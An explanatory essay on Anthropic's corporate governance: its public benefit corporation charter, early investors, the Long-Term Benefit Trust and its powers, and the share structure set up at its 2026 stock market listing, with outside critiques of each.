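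The wording has nonetheless lasted. Anthropic amended the charter again in September 2026, and *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous LessWrong writer loops (2026), still quotes the same clause.

If a simple majority is still enough to amend the clause, the founders' special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes, can supply that majority without any public votes. Under the old two-thirds rule, the founders would also have needed about a third of the public's votes. The board would have to propose the amendment first, and directors chosen by the Trust could refuse. Most of the founders would also have to agree. Lichtenberg explains that if they don't, their share's votes are split in the same proportion as the public's, which would leave the decision to outside investors. The share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

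The company could also change course without amending the clause. *Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that Anthropic and OpenAI reduced the influence of profit-focused shareholders but left their missions exposed to other powerful groups with an interest in profit. AI start-ups depend heavily on scarce talent and on the resources of large technology companies, and employees often hold equity. Under pressure from such groups, a board could gradually adopt a weaker interpretation of "responsibly" without a stockholder vote.

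## The 2021 Series A and the planned independent committee

A young company's first investors are usually best placed to pressure its board. Anthropic announced its first investors on 28 May 2021, with a $124 million Series A. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype, led the round. James McClave, Dustin Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt, the Center for Emerging Risk Research and others also invested. Anthropic gave no valuation. It planned to spend the money on making large AI systems easier to steer and interpret, on building human feedback into how it developed and released them, and on hiring.

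Three of the five named investors already gave money to causes close to Anthropic's mission, and none of the five was a venture capital firm. Tallinn had co-founded two organisations concerned with threats to humanity's survival, the Future of Life Institute and a research centre in Cambridge. Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, was the main funder of Open Philanthropy, which made grants for AI safety research. The Center for Emerging Risk Research, since renamed Polaris Ventures, was a nonprofit that worked on risks from new technology. Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was a more conventional technology investor. McClave, who is less well known, invested again in the second round.

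### Tallinn's reasons and his doubts

Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (April 2023) gives Tallinn's reasons for investing. He had put more than $100 million into start-ups, including AI companies that he backed because he thought the technology was dangerous and wanted to "displace money that doesn't care". He already knew Dario Amodei through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety group, and contacted him as soon as he heard that Amodei was leaving OpenAI. He liked the idea of a laboratory focused on safety, but even then he also thought "this is proliferation", because another competitor might speed up the whole field.

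Tallinn has since said that his policy is roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He argues that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, so if he had refused, venture capital firms would probably have funded Anthropic from the start. He thinks the founders didn't want the venture capitalists' profit motive to play a big part in their early strategy. If he is right, they chose their investors for much the same reason as they chose the PBC form. He also admits that shares in a private company are hard to sell, so his policy works badly if dangerous AI arrives soon.

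Anj Midha, another early investor, remembers the fundraising differently. According to the 20VC podcast episode *Anj Midha on Investing $300M into Anthropic* (2026), 21 of 22 venture capitalists turned the company down. He and Tallinn could both be right, since a founder needs only a few acceptances. But if Midha's version is closer to the truth, Tallinn's money and his worry about proliferation both mattered more to Anthropic's start than Tallinn suggests.

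By 2023 Tallinn thought that "Plan A failed". Anthropic and other laboratories he had funded had not signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a six-month pause. He told Semafor that Anthropic was far more safety-conscious than any other laboratory he had seen, but that it was still "dealing with dangerous stuff" and he was not sure anyone should be. Three years later, he said on the podcast Manifold that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, which Tallinn had also backed early, had once planned to build a comfortable lead, then stop and use the lead to work on safety. The plan stopped working once OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were all close behind, so on this account Tallinn's investment in Anthropic helped to undo it.

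He could have joined Anthropic's board, but thought a seat would conflict with his work at the Future of Life Institute. He argued instead for Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, who he felt would represent his concerns. In the Manifold interview he said that each stakeholder had less of a voice as the board grew, and that he had played no direct part in Anthropic's decision to delay its Mythos model. He didn't think he could make any AI company do something it didn't want to do, so even a sympathetic lead investor was evidently not going to supervise Anthropic for long.

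### Whether the round tested the form

Daniela Amodei has said that investors saw the PBC form as a strength. That is easy to believe of this group, because people who invest to displace less caring investors will naturally like a company whose directors may give up profit for the public's sake. But their view is little evidence of how an ordinary investor would react.

The Series A couldn't have tested the public benefit corporation form very hard, because Anthropic had no product and therefore no revenue to sacrifice. The second round, in 2022, wasn't much of a test either, because $500 million of the $580 million came from FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, which bought non-voting shares. Non-voting stockholders can complain if directors delay a product, but they can't vote to replace those directors.

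The 2023 Series C came closer, because a venture capital firm, Spark Capital, led it. Its investors accepted the PBC form, and in return Anthropic created a board seat for them and later investors to fill, so that their views would be represented directly. This suggests that commercial investors would tolerate the form as long as they had a director of their own, though it doesn't show that they saw the form as an advantage.

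### A committee to choose directors

The Series A documents also provided for a Long-Term Benefit Committee, a safeguard that did not depend on investors' goodwill. The committee would elect some of Anthropic's directors, starting with one in 2023. Anthropic disclosed the plan in a footnote to its 2023 governance post.

Anthropic wanted the committee to offset the stockholders' power to replace directors. A PBC board that held back a profitable model could win the resulting lawsuit and still lose its seats at the next election. Directors who expected this might release the model instead. If a separate body elected some of them, those directors would have less reason to fear angry stockholders.

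For its first two years, Anthropic's only safeguards were its PBC form and the goodwill of its investors. The planned committee never elected anyone. Anthropic later defended the gradual start, arguing that a young company often works best with few people to consult, and that a mature one needs more checks because it affects society more. Starting gradually was reasonable for a research group with nothing to sell, and it gave the company time to have lawyers look for weaknesses in the design.

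### The trust that replaced it

In 2023 Anthropic replaced the committee with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust has up to five trustees and elects directors through a special class of stock called Class T. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their successors after consulting the company. They can ask Anthropic for information. Morley and colleagues, the outside lawyers who drafted the arrangement, say the company may refuse in some cases, such as to protect customers' confidential information.

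*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) sets out the charter's timetable for expanding the Trust's power. The Trust could at first elect one of five directors. It would gain a second seat in May 2026 or once Anthropic had raised $5 billion, and a third in May 2027 or at $6 billion, whichever came first in each case. Anthropic raised far more than $6 billion, so the Trust gained the right to elect a majority before May 2027. The board later grew to seven, with four seats for the Trust.

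In April 2026 Daniela Amodei held one of those four seats. The other three directors the Trust had chosen were outsiders, including Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings. The stockholders' directors included Dario Amodei. In a dispute between the trustees and the founders, the Trust's majority would have depended on a founder's vote, at least until the trustees replaced her. Fried and Reiter believe the trustees could have replaced her at any time without giving a reason.

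For certain matters, the charter allowed an unpublished agreement with investors to require approval from either the preferred stockholders' director or at least 61% of the board. The Trust's four directors would have been only 57% of a board of seven. On any matter with that requirement, they could have blocked a proposal but would have needed another director's vote to pass one.

A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, and the required share would rise as the Trust gained power. Anthropic called this a "failsafe" and explained that it is rare to get something like the Trust right on the first try.

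AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had not shown the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The 2024 charter did not settle the matter, and AI Lab Watch reported that all the earlier concerns still stood in some form. Two years later, Fried and Reiter still described the supermajority as unspecified.

The founders' power to block an override depended on the exact percentage of stock it required. In February 2026, the seven founders each owned about $7 billion of a company worth $380 billion, or nearly 13% in total. They could have blocked an override by themselves only if it required more than about 87% of the stock.

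### The founders' share and the 2026 listing

Anthropic changed the balance of power again when it went public. Anthropic described a "novel capital and corporate governance structure" on the cover of its October 2026 registration statement. It has five classes of common stock, which Lichtenberg also explains:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, up to 49.9% of the total | Yes |
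| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on most matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |

The Trust therefore elects most of the directors, and the founders' single share can elect the rest. According to the filing, public stockholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". In 2021 the founders had wanted some directors whom investors did not choose. By the end of 2026, outside investors could not choose any directors as long as most of the founders agreed with one another.

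This removes much of the pressure that the committee was supposed to offset, but it relies on the founders, who have a financial interest themselves. According to Lichtenberg, each owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave about $4 billion. That wealth doesn't prove they will put profit first, but Anthropic thought financial interest mattered enough to keep the trustees free of it.

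Anthropic still raised a record $81.3 billion in its IPO, passing the $75 billion that SpaceX had raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). When the offering closed, Anthropic announced that the total had reached about $93.5 billion after the underwriters used their option to buy extra shares, and $119.5 billion with a private sale to technology companies. The initial $81.3 billion was more than 650 times the Series A.

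The listing partly answers the objection to the Series A, since most of these buyers presumably cared about returns. The PBC form clearly did not stop Anthropic from raising an enormous amount of money. But the buyers may have accepted the structure in order to own part of a fast-growing company, and many of them were used to having little say. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States had more than one class of stock, according to figures Lichtenberg cites.

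### Who can overrule whom

Fried and Reiter, both of Harvard Law School, are wary of bodies like the Trust. They call the members "self-appointed mission guardians", meaning people who can override investors for the sake of a mission and answer only to themselves. Critics usually worry that such people will give in to commercial pressure and do too little. Fried and Reiter think they may also do too much, harming both investors and the mission.

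Fried and Reiter's main example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who could override it to protect the brand's social mission. In July 2021 those directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli licensee. Unilever faced boycotts and lawsuits and lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee what it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently, against the directors' wishes. Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in OpenAI's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman, after which most of the directors and several safety-minded researchers left.

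Two cases are not much evidence for this argument, and nobody knows how safe OpenAI would be today if its board had done nothing. Still, the danger to Anthropic is real. If the Trust's directors blocked an important model and the researchers left to build it elsewhere, investors would lose money and the public might be no safer.

Fried and Reiter think the stockholder override, which they call a "kill switch", made this much less likely at Anthropic, because trustees who can lose their power have a reason to be careful. They suggest that this risk can explain why Anthropic adopted the override. Anthropic's original committee can't have been a response to the Ben & Jerry's dispute, which came two months after the Series A. The 2023 override could have been, but the company's stated reason was that designing something new is difficult.

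They also think investors would be unlikely to use the override if humanity were really in danger. This is the weakest part of their case. The trustees and investors would be most likely to clash over whether a danger was real, and investors who stood to lose hundreds of billions of dollars would have a strong motive to doubt it.

When Anthropic filed confidentially for its listing in June 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reported Fried's view that the trustees would probably back off if investors strongly objected to their plans. By October that headline looked out of date. Mowshowitz concluded that the founders would largely run Anthropic through their special share and could, together with the employees, overrule the Trust. On that reading, most of the people who can overrule the trustees now work at the company the trustees are supposed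 to oversee.

Anthropic's founders and staff could apparently defeat the Trust by voting, which is worrying in a different way. OpenAI's staff defeated their board in 2023 by threatening to leave. Anthropic's founders and staff may well care more about safety than an ordinary stockholder does, and they understand the models better. But a cautious board would interrupt their work, and many of them own stock.

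Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but thinks it looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The Trust's membership supports that description. One of the first five trustees, Paul Christiano, had founded an organisation that researches AI alignment, but none of the four trustees in October 2026 was known mainly for AI safety research. The fifth seat was empty.

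In 2023 Anthropic called the Trust an experiment and said it was not ready to offer the Trust as an example, because "we are empiricists and want to see how it works". Anthropic intended the Trust for extreme events, where the board might need encouragement to check a model for catastrophic risks instead of rushing it to market, and didn't expect the Trust to intervene in everyday commercial decisions.

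This is a fair defence of starting with an imperfect design and changing it later, but a less convincing reason for outsiders to trust the result, because Anthropic didn't say what would count as failure. Several quiet years could mean the Trust was restraining the company successfully or had never tried to. Fried told Gioino that another company might copy the structure if it worked at Anthropic for 10 or 15 years.
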